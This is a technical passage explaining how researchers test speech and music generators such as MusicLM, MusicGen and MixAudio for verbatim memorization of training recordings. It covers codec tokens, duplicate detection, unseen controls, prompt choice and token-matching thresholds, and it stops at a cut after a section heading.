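# Measuring verbatim memorization in generated speech and music

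## What it means for an audio model to copy its training data

Generative audio models produce speech, songs and instrumental music, usually from a written description, a script or lyrics. Developers train them on large collections of recordings, from which the models mostly learn general patterns, such as what a snare drum sounds like, which chords tend to follow one another, and how a voice rises at the end of a question. But a model can also retain a particular recording so closely that it can reproduce all or much of it, which researchers call memorization. This matters to musicians and record companies, whose work a model may reproduce for users without a licence, and to anyone whose voice is in a training set. In July 2026 a Munich court found that two models behind the song generator Suno infringed rights in six compositions, partly through memorization. *A Tutorial on Generative Models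 for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) summarizes the judgment, which is not yet final. Research so far has covered music much more than speech.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives a definition that fits sound as well as text, under which a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can recover from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that piece. On their account, memorization happens during training and is a property of the model, and a copy in the output is a symptom of it. Such an output is a reproduction, and extraction is the deliberate use of prompts to obtain one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a language model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out. Nothing suggests that audio models differ, so an audit that finds no copies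 doesn't rule out memorization. It may have used the wrong prompts or a comparison that missed the copies.

### How the models make sound

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that give the height of the sound wave at regular intervals. At a sampling rate of 32 kHz, there are 32,000 samples per second. Predicting that many numbers one by one is slow, so nearly all current generators produce a much shorter description of the sound, which a separate decoder turns into samples.

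One family of models writes the description as a string of symbols, much as a language model writes text. The symbols come from a neural codec, a pair of networks that compress audio and restore it. Modrzejewski and colleagues work through the numbers for MusicGen, an open music generator from Meta. Its codec advances through 32 kHz sound 640 samples at a time, which makes 50 frames a second, and the encoder turns each frame into a vector e. Then comes residual quantization. The codec finds the entry closest to e in a table of 2,048 stored vectors, writes down the entry's index, and subtracts the entry from e. The remainder, or residual, goes to a second table, then to a third and a fourth. Starting from r₀ = e, round q picks

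z_q = the k that minimizes ‖r_(q−1) − C_(q,k)‖, and sets r_q = r_(q−1) − C_(q,z_q),

where C_(q,k) is the kth entry of table q. Each index z_q is an audio token. The first token of a frame is a rough sketch and the later ones are corrections. Four tokens a frame make 200 a second, or 6,000 for a 30-second clip.

A transformer, the kind of network that underlies chatbots, learns to predict each of these tokens from the ones before it and from the text prompt. It then generates a new sequence by either drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities or always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding). The codec's decoder turns the finished token sequence into sound.

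Some systems generate another kind of token before the codec tokens. *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google model that first generates 25 semantic tokens for each second of music, which carry the longer-range structure, and then 600 acoustic tokens, which carry the detail of the sound. Only the acoustic tokens come from a codec and can go straight to its decoder. Speech generators use codec tokens in much the same way. VALL-E predicts the first layer of tokens one after another and then fills in the remaining layers without going step by step through time (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*).

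Latent diffusion, the other main design, often works on something closer to a picture. A spectrogram is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other, and each cell holds the energy of the sound at that moment and pitch. A mel spectrogram spaces its frequency bands roughly as human hearing does. An autoencoder compresses the spectrogram into a small array of numbers, the latent h₀. Training mixes random noise ε into it,

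h_t = α_t h₀ + σ_t ε,

with more noise at larger t, and a network learns to estimate ε from the noisy array and the caption. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, the network estimates the noise, the sampler removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, 200 times in the experiments that Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) ran for *Generation or Replication* on TANGO, a text-to-sound model. A decoder turns the clean latent into a mel spectrogram, and a further network, the vocoder, turns that into samples. Other diffusion systems compress the waveform directly, and many recent song generators are hybrids in which a token model plans the song and a diffusion model renders it.

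The model's design determines what a tester can compare when looking for copies. A token model produces a sequence of tokens, which a tester can compare with the token sequences of the training recordings, and it also gives a probability for every token. A pure diffusion model has no token sequence, and its probability for a given clip has no closed form, so testers usually have to compare the audio itself.

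### Why exact matching fails

The usual test for memorized text requires an exact match. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string s as extractable if the training data contain some prefix p followed by s, and the model, given p and decoding greedily, outputs exactly s. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that exact matching is still the most common approach, both in research and in the reports that accompany new language models. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022) that this test is too narrow even for text, because a model barred from copying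 word for word still produced close paraphrases of its training data.

A copied paragraph of text normally comes out as the same characters, but a copied recording can differ from the original just enough for exact matching to miss it, even when no listener could tell the two apart.

Two recordings can sound almost the same and still have very different sample values, because those values depend on phase, which people hardly hear. Phase is the point in its cycle that each frequency component has reached at a given moment. A mel spectrogram discards it, so a vocoder has to generate its own. *FlowTSE* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a system that isolates one talker from a mixture of voices, comparing an ordinary vocoder with one that also took phase information from the mixture. The two vocoders scored nearly the same on PESQ, a standard estimate of perceived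 speech quality, at 2.58 and 2.48. On SI-SDR, which measures how well the output lines up sample by sample with the true recording, they scored −25.64 and 10.81 decibels. At 10.81 decibels the matching part of the signal has about twelve times the energy of the error, while at −25.64 the error has more than 350 times the energy of the matching part. *Spectral Codecs* (2024) found the same pattern with human ratings in place of PESQ. Most of the codecs it tested did not differ significantly in listeners' ratings, but those that estimate phase from a spectrogram did badly on SI-SDR because their output was out of alignment with the original.

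Tokens are less fragile than samples, but they can still change when the audio doesn't. Liu and colleagues encoded 0.2-second slices of speech twice, once cut out on their own and once as part of the whole recording. A text tokenizer would have given identical tokens both times. EnCodec, the codec family that MusicGen uses, gave the same token in 47% of positions when it had six layers of tables and in 33% when it had eleven. In the first three layers the figure was 61%. Another codec, FunCodec, stayed below 7%. The tokens differ because an encoder also uses the sound on either side of each frame. Much of each slice lay close to a cut, so longer passages probably agree better. Still, an exact match over five seconds of MusicGen's output would need a thousand tokens to agree.

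Decoding also adds variation, so outputs with identical semantic tokens can sound different. When Agostinelli and colleagues held MusicLM's text prompt and semantic tokens fixed and ran the acoustic stage several times, the results shared a genre, a rhythm and part of the main melody, but differed in reverb, distortion and sometimes instruments. For TANGO, Bralios and colleagues suggest that the vocoder, which was trained on other data, may account for small differences between outputs and the training clips they resemble.

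Newer definitions of memorization for text relax exact equality, but they help only partly with audio. One kind allows the output to differ slightly from the target. Another uses the probability that a model, sampling at random, would output the target string, and counts the string as extractable if that probability exceeds some minimum, such as one in a thousand. A tester can compute this probability for a token-based audio model. But if many token strings decode to what a listener would call the same recording, the probability of producing the recording is the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any single string understates it.

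In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) compare using a text metric on images to ruling that a passage was not memorized because it came out in italics. For music, they go further and would count a melody as similar even when it is faster, higher in pitch or under background noise. Listeners hear these changes clearly, unlike a change of phase. Whether the result is still a copy depends on which part of the original is being compared.

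### Recording, composition, words and voice

Barnett and colleagues list three elements of music that copyright can cover: the lyrics, the individual recording, and the original parts of the composition. Voice is a fourth element, and often the most important one for speech.

Suppose a training set contains a pop chorus in A major, and a model outputs the same chorus in C major, three semitones higher, with a different singer and a new backing track. Every sung frequency is multiplied by 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, so an A at 440 Hz becomes a C at about 523 Hz. The output doesn't reproduce the recording, because the voice, timbre, room sound, breaths and exact pitches are all different, although the rhythm of the syllables may still line up. It does reproduce the whole composition, because a melody consists of the steps between notes, and these stay the same when every note moves by the same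 amount. The lyrics are also unchanged, so a transcript of the output would match a transcript of the original. In the usual terms, this is a composition-level copy with copied lyrics, while a recording-level copy would have to match both the sound and the notes or words. A test that checks only for copied recordings would therefore miss this copy.

Other outputs copy other combinations:

| Output | Recording | Composition | Words | Voice |
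|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original chorus, slightly altered by a vocoder | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The chorus in another key with another singer | no | yes | yes | no |
| The chorus melody on solo guitar | no | yes | no | no |
| A new song in the original singer's voice | no | no | no | yes |
| An audiobook sentence in a different voice | no | does not apply | yes | no |
| A new sentence in the audiobook narrator's voice | no | does not apply | no | yes |

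In many systems, the user supplies the words. A text-to-speech model reads the script it receives, so matching words are not evidence that it memorized a recording. Matching delivery would be evidence, for example if the output reproduced the pauses of one training clip or a microphone click in it. The same holds for models that set lyrics to music. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that the open song generator YuE can replicate an existing song when given its exact lyrics. The evidence of memorization in such an output is the melody, because the prompt supplied only the lyrics.

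Unlike the other things a model can copy, a voice isn't tied to a single recording. A model could learn a speaker's voice from fifty clips without retaining any one of them. Copying the voice would then fall outside Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which requires a specific piece of training data. A copied voice needs its own measurement because it can still expose a person.

### Commonplace material and where definitions draw the line

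A match between generated audio and a training recording is evidence of memorization only if the match would be unlikely without it. Two recordings of steady hiss look alike on a spectrogram, thousands of songs share the same four chords, and two call centres may answer the phone with the same greeting. A model that has learned these common patterns will produce them even if it has not memorized any particular recording.

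Bralios and colleagues define an output as replicating training data when it contains "nearly-identical complex spectro-temporal patterns", meaning arrangements of energy across pitch and time, such as a bark followed by two shouts at particular moments. They include the word "complex" to exclude stationary noise and constant tones. They concede that "nearly-identical" is imprecise but argue that it is good enough for exploratory work.

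Whether a musical element is commonplace depends more on convention than on acoustics, so people have to judge it. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited MixAudio, which generates stems (separate recordings of one instrument's or voice's part in a song). Three listeners sorted the suspicious outputs, using one category for pairs that share only stock elements such as a familiar chord progression. They put six outputs in this category out of 25 that MixAudio had generated from tracks outside its training data and that CLEWS, a model for recognising different versions of a composition, had flagged. The token comparison for MusicLM had a similar problem, because its closest approximate matches were repetitive sequences with few distinct tokens.

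Text researchers distinguish memorization from coincidence mainly by length. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) requires a passage to be both close to the original and long enough that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation, even though this test will miss some real copies. Length is a weaker guide in audio, because a minute of steady rain is long but contains very little that could identify it. It also matters whether the match is in the words or in the recording. The words of a common call-centre greeting don't prove copying on their own. If the output also has the voice, hesitation and background hum of one training clip, it matches the recording itself, and chance is no longer a good explanation.

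Definitions differ in how close a match must be and which layers they cover, so the re-sung chorus may count as a copy under one and not another. *Stable Audio Open* (2024), which presents an open text-to-audio model, describes memorization as "exact copies". The paper reports that listening to the outputs closest to the training data turned up none, but a chorus in a new key with a new singer would hardly have qualified. It would probably fail the spectro-temporal definition too, since its whole pattern has moved up the frequency axis. Barnett and colleagues use the term approximate memorization when the similarity between three-second clips passes a threshold. They measure that similarity on embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to clips so that similar ones lie close together. The chorus might pass or fail depending on the network, and clips with similar instruments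 could score high without sharing a melody.

Kim and colleagues would count the chorus melody as a copy. Their Type I is an output that matches a training stem in composition and timbre, and their Type II is one that repeats the composition in a different timbre, provided the copied element is central to the piece. If the element is incidental, they record the case separately as minor. For music, this is the most useful of these definitions because it identifies which layer was copied and how much it matters to the piece. However, MixAudio generates no vocals, so the audit does not cover words or voices. Copying rates measured under different definitions are not comparable, and none of the definitions determines what a court would find, since courts apply their own standards of similarity.

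### Imitating a style and following a prompt

A generated song in the style of a well-known artist may share its tempo, chords and production with dozens of training tracks without copying any of them. Cooper and Grimmelmann write that not all learning is memorization, and that much of what generative models do is generalize from large amounts of data. *Ghost in the Encoder* similarly distinguishes imitating an artist from replicating a particular song. It cites a method that uses lists of publicly available tags to steer a generator towards an artist's habits, though the evidence that the method works is anecdotal. Kim and colleagues note that a resemblance in rhythm, harmony or playing style doesn't show that a model used a particular track, because other tracks in the training data may have the same features. If a model has memorized a track, its output should resemble that track far more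 than it resembles others by the same artist or in the same genre.

Audio that the user supplies is a separate source of false alarms. MusicLM can take a hummed or whistled tune and return it in another style, and VALL-E and its successors can take a short sample of a voice and continue speaking in it. In both cases, the tune or voice appears in the output because the user supplied it. MixAudio works only from supplied audio. When Kim and colleagues replaced its prompt recording with one from another track, the output's similarity in timbre to the new prompt rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the old one fell from 0.92 to 0.64. Kim and colleagues therefore count an output as memorized only if it reproduces a training stem other than the inputs.

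That rule is hard to apply when the training set contains a second entry for the recording that the prompt came from, as it did in 31 of the 32 cases that listeners confirmed. The match could have come from the prompt or from memory, and listeners could not tell which. Kim and colleagues counted these cases as memorization but reported them separately, which seems right, because a single combined figure would have made the model look far more prone to copying than the evidence supports.

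In the one remaining case, MixAudio reproduced a training recording that was not among its inputs. It did so in all eight repeat runs with the original accompaniment as context, but in none without it, so a prompt can bring out a memorized recording without containing it. The same reasoning applies when a test gives the model the opening of a training recording to continue, so only the part after the prompt can count as a copy.

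## Preparing the test: reference recordings, controls and prompts

Audio has no standard memorization test. Kim and colleagues list six music generators whose developers tested for memorization by looking for different kinds of match. The preparation is much the same in every case, though. A tester searches the training recordings for duplicates, sets aside comparable recordings that were not used in training, and decides which prompts to use and how often to run each one. Mistakes at this stage can inflate the measured copying rate or hide copies that a good comparison method would have caught.

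### Searching the training set for duplicates

The reference set is the collection of training recordings that a tester compares with the model's outputs. *Ghost in the Encoder* notes that earlier work on generative models found that repetition makes memorization more likely, so recordings that appear more than once in the set are a good place to look for copies. Duplicates also make copies harder to count, because one copied output may match three entries for the same song, and a second entry for a prompt's own recording causes the ambiguity seen with MixAudio.

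Bralios and colleagues came across duplicates while testing TANGO. Its training set, AudioCaps, holds about 45,000 captioned clips, and when they compared the clips with one another, some pairs scored suspiciously high. To find the duplicates, they reduced each clip to a coarse mel spectrogram with 16 frequency bands and scored every pair by how similar the two spectrograms were. Some sounds resemble nearly everything, so they corrected each clip's scores by subtracting half its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in a separate set of 1,000 clips. The correction depends on which clip comes first in the pair, so the score S_ij of clip i against clip j can differ from S_ji. They linked two clips only if both scores passed the threshold:

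A_ij = 1 if S_ij > 0.5025 and S_ji > 0.5025, and 0 otherwise.

The clips and links form a graph, and each connected group in it is a candidate set of duplicates. If clip A links to B and B links to C, all three fall into one group, even if A and C are not very similar. This helps when someone has edited a recording several times, but it can also group sounds that are merely alike, so a person has to inspect every group. In the AudioCaps graph, 88 of the 276 groups were true clusters of duplicates, holding 257 clips in total. Some of these clips came from different YouTube videos with the same intro effects. Bralios and colleagues found no generated clips that copied any of the 257, but they generated only one output per caption.

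Other audio collections have duplicates too. *Long-Form Music Generation with Latent Diffusion* (Evans, Zukowski and colleagues, 2024) found 5,566 repeated recordings among the 806,284 files used to train the music generator Stable Audio 2 (about 0.7%). It compared embeddings from CLAP, a network that places sounds near matching descriptions, with a threshold set by hand so that only exact replicas passed. The same method found 3,693 repeats in the part of *Stable Audio Open*'s training data that came from the sound library Freesound (0.8%), and 856 in the much smaller part from the Free Music Archive (6%). The share was far higher in a large collection of songs stored as notes, where *On the de-duplication of the Lakh MIDI dataset* (2025) identified 38,134 files (21.4%) as duplicates with high confidence. It still considered looser duplicates an open problem.

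No single method finds every kind of duplicate. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), which describes a web-scale audio collection, used three in sequence. The first compared hashes, short codes computed from the sample values, and removed 151.1 million clips with identical audio. The second compared audio fingerprints, which can recognise a recording after compression or added noise, and removed another 1.2 million. The third compared embeddings and removed 18.2 million more. Embeddings can group clips that are similar without being copies. This does little harm when cleaning a dataset, but an audit that treats such clips as duplicates will get its count wrong.

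Whether two items count as duplicates also depends on the kind of copy the test is for. *PDMX* (2024), a collection of public-domain sheet music, calls the idea of a duplicate ill-defined, because two scores of one song may have different arrangements and instruments. Two performances of a song are separate items in a test for recording-level copies, but they belong together in a test for composition-level copies, since an output that repeats the melody could have come from either. It makes sense to keep every version in the reference set, label the groups, and count a match to any member as one match to the group.

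### Recordings the model never saw

Two recordings can resemble each other by chance, so a similarity score means little until the tester knows how high scores can get by chance alone. To find out, the tester runs the same procedure on controls, which are recordings that the model never saw but that otherwise resemble the ones under test. This gives a null distribution, the spread of scores between pairs known not to be copies.

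An experiment with text shows why a memorization test needs unseen passages as controls. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, the model reproduced the next ten exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore just predictable text. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so an exact match was much stronger evidence of memorization.

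Good controls share the source, format and length of the training recordings, along with anything else that could affect the score. For a music model, they might be tracks from the same labels and genres, released after the developer collected the training data. Studio recordings would be poor controls for a training set of phone calls, because the background noise alone would separate the two. With N controls, a tester can't certify a false-positive rate below 1/(N+1), so certifying a rate of 1% requires at least 99 controls.

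Controls can contain training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* used the 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* as a control for *The Hunger Games*, and had to remove the novel's quotations from Poe's "The Raven", which the model was likely to know. A new song that samples an old one, or a podcast episode that opens with the usual theme, would cause the same problem. In the MixAudio audit, one detector flagged 25 outputs from supposedly unseen tracks, and 9 of them matched a training duplicate of the prompt's recording. Contaminated controls at least make false positives less likely, because they raise the score that a real copy has to beat.

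Speech poses a further complication because one person may appear in many recordings. *Nufo* (2026) combined three sources of recorded Ewe, a West African language, into a benchmark for speech recognition. Comparing hashes showed that 789 recordings were in both the training and validation sets, and 699 in both the training and test sets. The benchmark's creators removed the duplicates, but 52 speakers had also appeared in both training and validation, and 51 in both training and test. Whether shared speakers are a problem for a memorization test depends on what it measures. If it measures whether a model repeats a training clip, the best control is an unseen sentence by the same speaker on the same microphone, because any resemblance in voice or background then affects the training clip and the control equally. A test for copied voices needs speakers who are absent from the training set.

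Sometimes no closely matched control exists. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* gives the example of Arthur Conan Doyle, who can't write any more Sherlock Holmes stories. The same problem arises with a singer who has died. A tester can still use other singers of the same period and style as controls, but should say so, because the comparison then rules out fewer alternative explanations.

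### Choosing prompts

The choice of prompt determines what a copy would show, and each kind of prompt has its own way of misleading.

| Prompt | What a copy would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Caption of a training recording | The description alone can bring out the recording | A vague caption fits thousands of recordings |
| Opening seconds of a training recording | The model can continue the recording | Repetitive music can match by repeating the prompt |
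| All the inputs used in training | The recording comes out under favourable conditions | The inputs may already contain part of the answer |
| Lyrics of a training song | The words can bring out the melody or the recording | Matching words prove nothing |
| Prompts unrelated to the training set | Ordinary users could receive copies | Copies may be too rare to find |

Tests of text-to-audio models usually use training captions as prompts. Bralios and colleagues used every caption in AudioCaps. The Stable Audio Open test, which found no copies, used prompts from the repeated recordings and 11,000 random training prompts. A recording's caption can vary during training, however. Stable Audio Open was trained with a random selection of each recording's metadata, which for music could include the artist, album and title. Work on image models has found that very specific captions can trigger copying,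 so a tester should include the most detailed version of each caption, not only a short one like "ambient, loop".

Giving a model the opening of a recording is a stronger test, but it only works with models that can continue audio. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) reports earlier work in which MusicGen reproduced exact or nearly exact fragments when prompted with training samples. The length of the opening also matters, which Agostinelli and colleagues tested with MusicLM. Supplying all the original inputs is a stronger test still. Kim and colleagues did this for 497 outputs because they considered it the setting most likely to reproduce memorized recordings, and generated another 497 from tracks outside the training split. They also expect lyrics to be effective, because lyrics are unusually specific and have already led other generators to reproduce training songs.

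None of these prompts gives a good estimate of how often an ordinary user would receive a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, distinguish extraction from regurgitation, where training data appears unintentionally. They write that researchers have rarely studied how often regurgitation happens, even in language models. The best estimate would come from a random sample of real users' requests. Evans and colleagues came closer to this than most by adding 586 captions from a separate music dataset, and found no copies in the resulting outputs either. But those captions describe existing recordings, and people asking for new music may write quite different prompts.

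### Extraction with and without the original

In discoverable extraction, the tester already has the training recording. The text version of this test gives the model a prefix from a training passage and checks whether the continuation matches exactly. For audio, the tester would usually use a similarity threshold instead of an exact match.

A minimum match length for audio has to be set in seconds, because the token counts used for text are too short. Text researchers commonly require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. At MusicGen's 200 tokens a second, 50 tokens last a quarter of a second, barely long enough for one drum hit. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute takes about 15 seconds to say 37 words, which would be about 3,000 tokens at MusicGen's rate.

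In blind extraction, the tester doesn't have the original and has to recognise a copy after generating it, perhaps by searching a catalogue of published music. This is closer to the position of an outsider testing a commercial service. An output that recurs across random seeds is worth investigating even before anyone knows what it might copy, although a model whose outputs vary little will also repeat itself. Blind tests miss copies of any training recording that isn't in the catalogue, so they are particularly weak for private speech.

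Of the two approaches, discoverable extraction is better for finding out what a model retains, because the tester can target each recording in turn. AIhub's *rethinking llm memorization* (2024) objects that this kind of test is too permissive and easy to evade. Both objections have some force for audio. A loop could count as memorized just because it is predictable, and a developer could block exact continuations while leaving the memorized recording in the model. Controls deal with predictable loops, while varied prompts and a comparison that accepts near matches help with blocking.

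### Counting the attempts

Most generators involve some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a copy on one run and something new on the next. Suppose that each run has probability p of producing a copy of a given recording. The probability that one run fails is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one copy in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

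To reach a probability P of seeing a copy, the tester needs

n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p).

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a 50-token passage that Pythia 12B, an open language model, had a 16.2% chance of reproducing on each run. On average, the passage would appear after about six runs, and 17 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it. Greedy decoding never produced it. The first 36 tokens were right, but the correct next token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the passage there. Repeating a greedy test doesn't help, because every run gives the same output.

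A copying rate therefore has to be reported with the number of runs per prompt. If every recording in a test has a 1% chance of being copied on each run, a tester who runs each prompt once will find copies of about 1% of the recordings. With 10 runs per prompt, the figure is 9.6%, and with 100 it is 63%. The share of outputs that are copies stays at 1% throughout, but it would also be 1% if the model copied one recording in a hundred every time and never copied the others. In that case, extra runs would find nothing new. A useful report gives both rates and the number of runs per prompt.

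When the target is one exact token sequence, the tester can calculate p from a token model's probabilities without sampling. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends this calculation to language models that fill in tokens by diffusion. For audio diffusion models that work on a continuous latent, the tester must estimate p by generating many outputs and counting copies. Even if no copies are found, p may be above zero. A recording with p = 3% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Similarly, one run for each of 257 duplicated AudioCaps clips, with no copies found, is compatible with an average copying rate of up to about 1.2%, even if the search would have caught every copy.

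At the other extreme, a model can retain material that nobody could extract by sampling. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author and found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. For audio, 100,000 attempts at one 30-second clip would produce more than 830 hours of sound to search, so the realistic limit on attempts is probably lower.

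### What makes an extraction valid

Lemley and Cooper agree with Cooper and Grimmelmann that extraction reveals memorization but doesn't create it. When Lemley, Cooper and their colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a short opening from the first *Harry Potter* book, it generated nearly the whole book. The opening didn't contain the remaining 300 pages, so the information must have come from the model. The same method failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel that was also in the training data, though the model may still have retained some of it.

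Haviv and colleagues object that extraction depends too much on prompts and prior knowledge to show what a model itself contains. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system turns vague signals into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that a language model has no such separate system, because it generates the copied text itself. Most audio generators do have one, a decoder or vocoder. But it works from the tokens or latent that the generator gives it and does the same job for every output, so it is an unlikely source for the melody of a particular song. Tests on unseen recordings offer a check, because their outputs pass through the same decoder.

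The argument works only if the test rules out both chance and copying from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* shows how badly copying can distort the results. In its experiment, a chat version of OLMo 2 was asked to repeat passages supplied in the prompt, and did so correctly for 70.1% of 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of 3,000 unseen ones. Without the unseen passages, the 70.1% could be mistaken for a very high extraction rate. Searching for a prompt that works can mislead in a similar way. One published method searches for a short string of tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It succeeded with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said years after the model's training ended.

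Prompts can give away the answer less obviously. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises a study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from language models. The study prompted the models with detailed summaries about half as long as the original excerpts, generated 100 outputs from each summary, and counted every run of at least five words that matched anywhere in the book. A book of 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, with about a hundred times as much text as the book. The study removed some overlaps with the prompts but had no unseen books for comparison. Cooper accepts its longest matches, of hundreds of words, as genuine extraction but rejects the 85–90% figure. An audio test could go wrong in the same way if it gave a model a song's chords and structure, generated thousands of versions,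 and added up every matching bar.

Music also repeats itself, so a model prompted with the opening of a track may reproduce what follows without having memorized it. If the first four bars of a dance track are a loop, a model that continues the loop will match the next four bars almost perfectly, even if it has never encountered the track. A tester can check for this by comparing the output with the prompt as well as with the rest of the original. The strongest evidence of memorization is a match to something that couldn't be predicted from the opening, such as a melody that enters later.

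## Matching the model's own audio tokens

For models that generate audio tokens, a tester can run discoverable extraction almost exactly as for text, by giving the model the tokens from a recording's opening and comparing its continuation with the recording's next tokens. The tester doesn't have to turn the output into sound, so testing thousands of recordings takes little compute. But the tester needs both the model's tokens and its training data, and often only the developer has them. The teams that built MusicLM and MusicGen ran two well-known tests of this kind.

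### Exact matches in MusicLM

Agostinelli and colleagues published the MusicLM test in 2023, adapting the method of *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested only the model's first stage, which generates the semantic tokens. For each randomly drawn training clip, they prompted the model with 12 tokens summarizing the clip's overall sound and with the clip's first 0 to 10 seconds (up to 250 semantic tokens). The 12 tokens came from MuLan, a network that, like CLAP, places music near matching descriptions. MuLan normally derives these tokens from the user's text, but in the test it derived them from the recording. The model then generated the next 125 semantic tokens (5 seconds) with greedy decoding.

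An exact match required all 125 tokens to agree with the recording. Fewer than 0.2% of the clips passed, even with a 10-second opening.

This is a very strict criterion. A model that gets each token of a memorized clip right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 125 right only 0.99^125 ≈ 28% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because each token the model generates depends on the ones before it, so one wrong token can change the rest of the continuation. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations instead of one, helps a little. In the experiments on text, a search with 100 candidates extracted just under 2 percentage points more than greedy decoding on average.

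The length of the opening mattered much more in those experiments. The largest model completed 33% of the test sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Google trained MusicLM's semantic stage on 30-second passages, so the test could have used openings of up to 25 seconds, which might have led the model to produce more copies.

### Approximate matches by transport cost

Agostinelli and colleagues also looked for near matches, because token sequences that look different can still sound alike. Their method ignores the order of the tokens and compares how often each one occurs. Each of the 1,024 possible semantic tokens stands for a cluster of similar sounds, and the distance D_ij between the centres of clusters i and j measures how different two tokens are. Counting the tokens in the output and in the true continuation gives two histograms, and the method finds the cheapest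 way to turn one into the other. If a and b are the histograms, scaled so that each adds up to 1, the cost is

cost(a, b) = min_P Σ_ij P_ij D_ij, where Σ_j P_ij = a_i and Σ_i P_ij = b_j.

Here P_ij is the share of tokens that changes from i to j, and a lower cost means a closer match. Suppose the recording contains token A 75 times and token B 50 times, while the output contains A 70 times, B 50 times and token C 5 times. Five tokens have to change from A to C, so the cost is 5/125 × D_AC. If A and C stand for nearly the same sound, D_AC is small, so the cost is close to zero.

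To find out how low the cost gets by chance, Agostinelli and colleagues shuffled the recordings and compared each output with the continuation of a different clip. The costs of these mismatched pairs formed a null distribution. They set the threshold at 0.85, and fewer than 0.01% of the mismatched pairs scored below it. This threshold depends on the distances between MusicLM's own clusters, so anyone using the method on another model has to recalibrate it.

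At this threshold, about 1% of the examples had approximate matches. The share rose with the length of the opening, but some outputs matched even when the model had only the 12 summary tokens and no opening.

A rate of 1% is more than a hundred times the false-positive rate, so chance resemblance between unrelated clips can't explain most of these matches. Predictability might explain many of them, though. The output and the true continuation follow the same opening, and the summary tokens describe the clip the tester is looking for. If the prompt calls for slow solo piano, the output will probably share many tokens with the recording, whether or not the model has memorized it. Mismatched pairs don't measure this effect, but a run on tracks the model had never seen would have.

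### MusicGen's 80% rule

In *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023) used a similar design for MusicGen but changed the tokens and the rule for a near match. MusicGen has no semantic tokens, so they compared only the first and coarsest of the four codec tokens in each frame. Modrzejewski and colleagues put the codec's full rate at 2,200 bits per second, of which the first token accounts for a quarter. Two outputs could therefore match on every token tested and still differ in the finer detail of the sound.

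The test used 20,000 random training examples. The model received the opening of each one and its conditioning information, such as the text description, then generated 250 tokens (5 seconds) with greedy decoding. An output counted as a partial match if at least 200 of the 250 tokens (80%) were the same as in the training example.

| | MusicLM | MusicGen |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens compared | Semantic, 25 a second | First codec layer, 50 a second |
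| Continuation | 125 tokens, 5 seconds | 250 tokens, 5 seconds |
| Exact match | All tokens agree | All tokens agree |
| Near match | Histogram cost below 0.85 | At least 80% of tokens agree |
| Basis for the near-match threshold | Mismatched pairs | Fixed in advance |

The exact-match rates of the two tests aren't comparable, even though both continuations last five seconds, because the tests differ in how many tokens must match and in what those tokens describe. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right would pass the 125-token test 28% of the time but the 250-token test only 8% of the time.

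Copet and colleagues ran the test on three versions of MusicGen, with 300 million, 1.5 billion and 3.3 billion parameters, and varied the length of the opening. They present the results only as curves, with no percentages or discussion in the text. In *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) interpret these results as evidence of both exact and partial memorization. The test had no control on unseen music, so it is hard to know how many of the partial matches the models could have predicted without memorizing the music.

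*ChatMusician* (2024) applies the 80% rule to written music. It describes a language model that composes in ABC notation, which writes notes as letters. For 500 random training samples, the paper reports exact matches of 0.02% and partial matches of 0.24%. These can't be shares of 500 single outputs, since one output in 500 is already 0.2%. The test may have used several outputs per sample, or the figures may be proportions mislabeled as percentages. In the second case, the true rates would be 2% and 24%, so neither figure is safe to cite as a low rate.

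### A shift of one token

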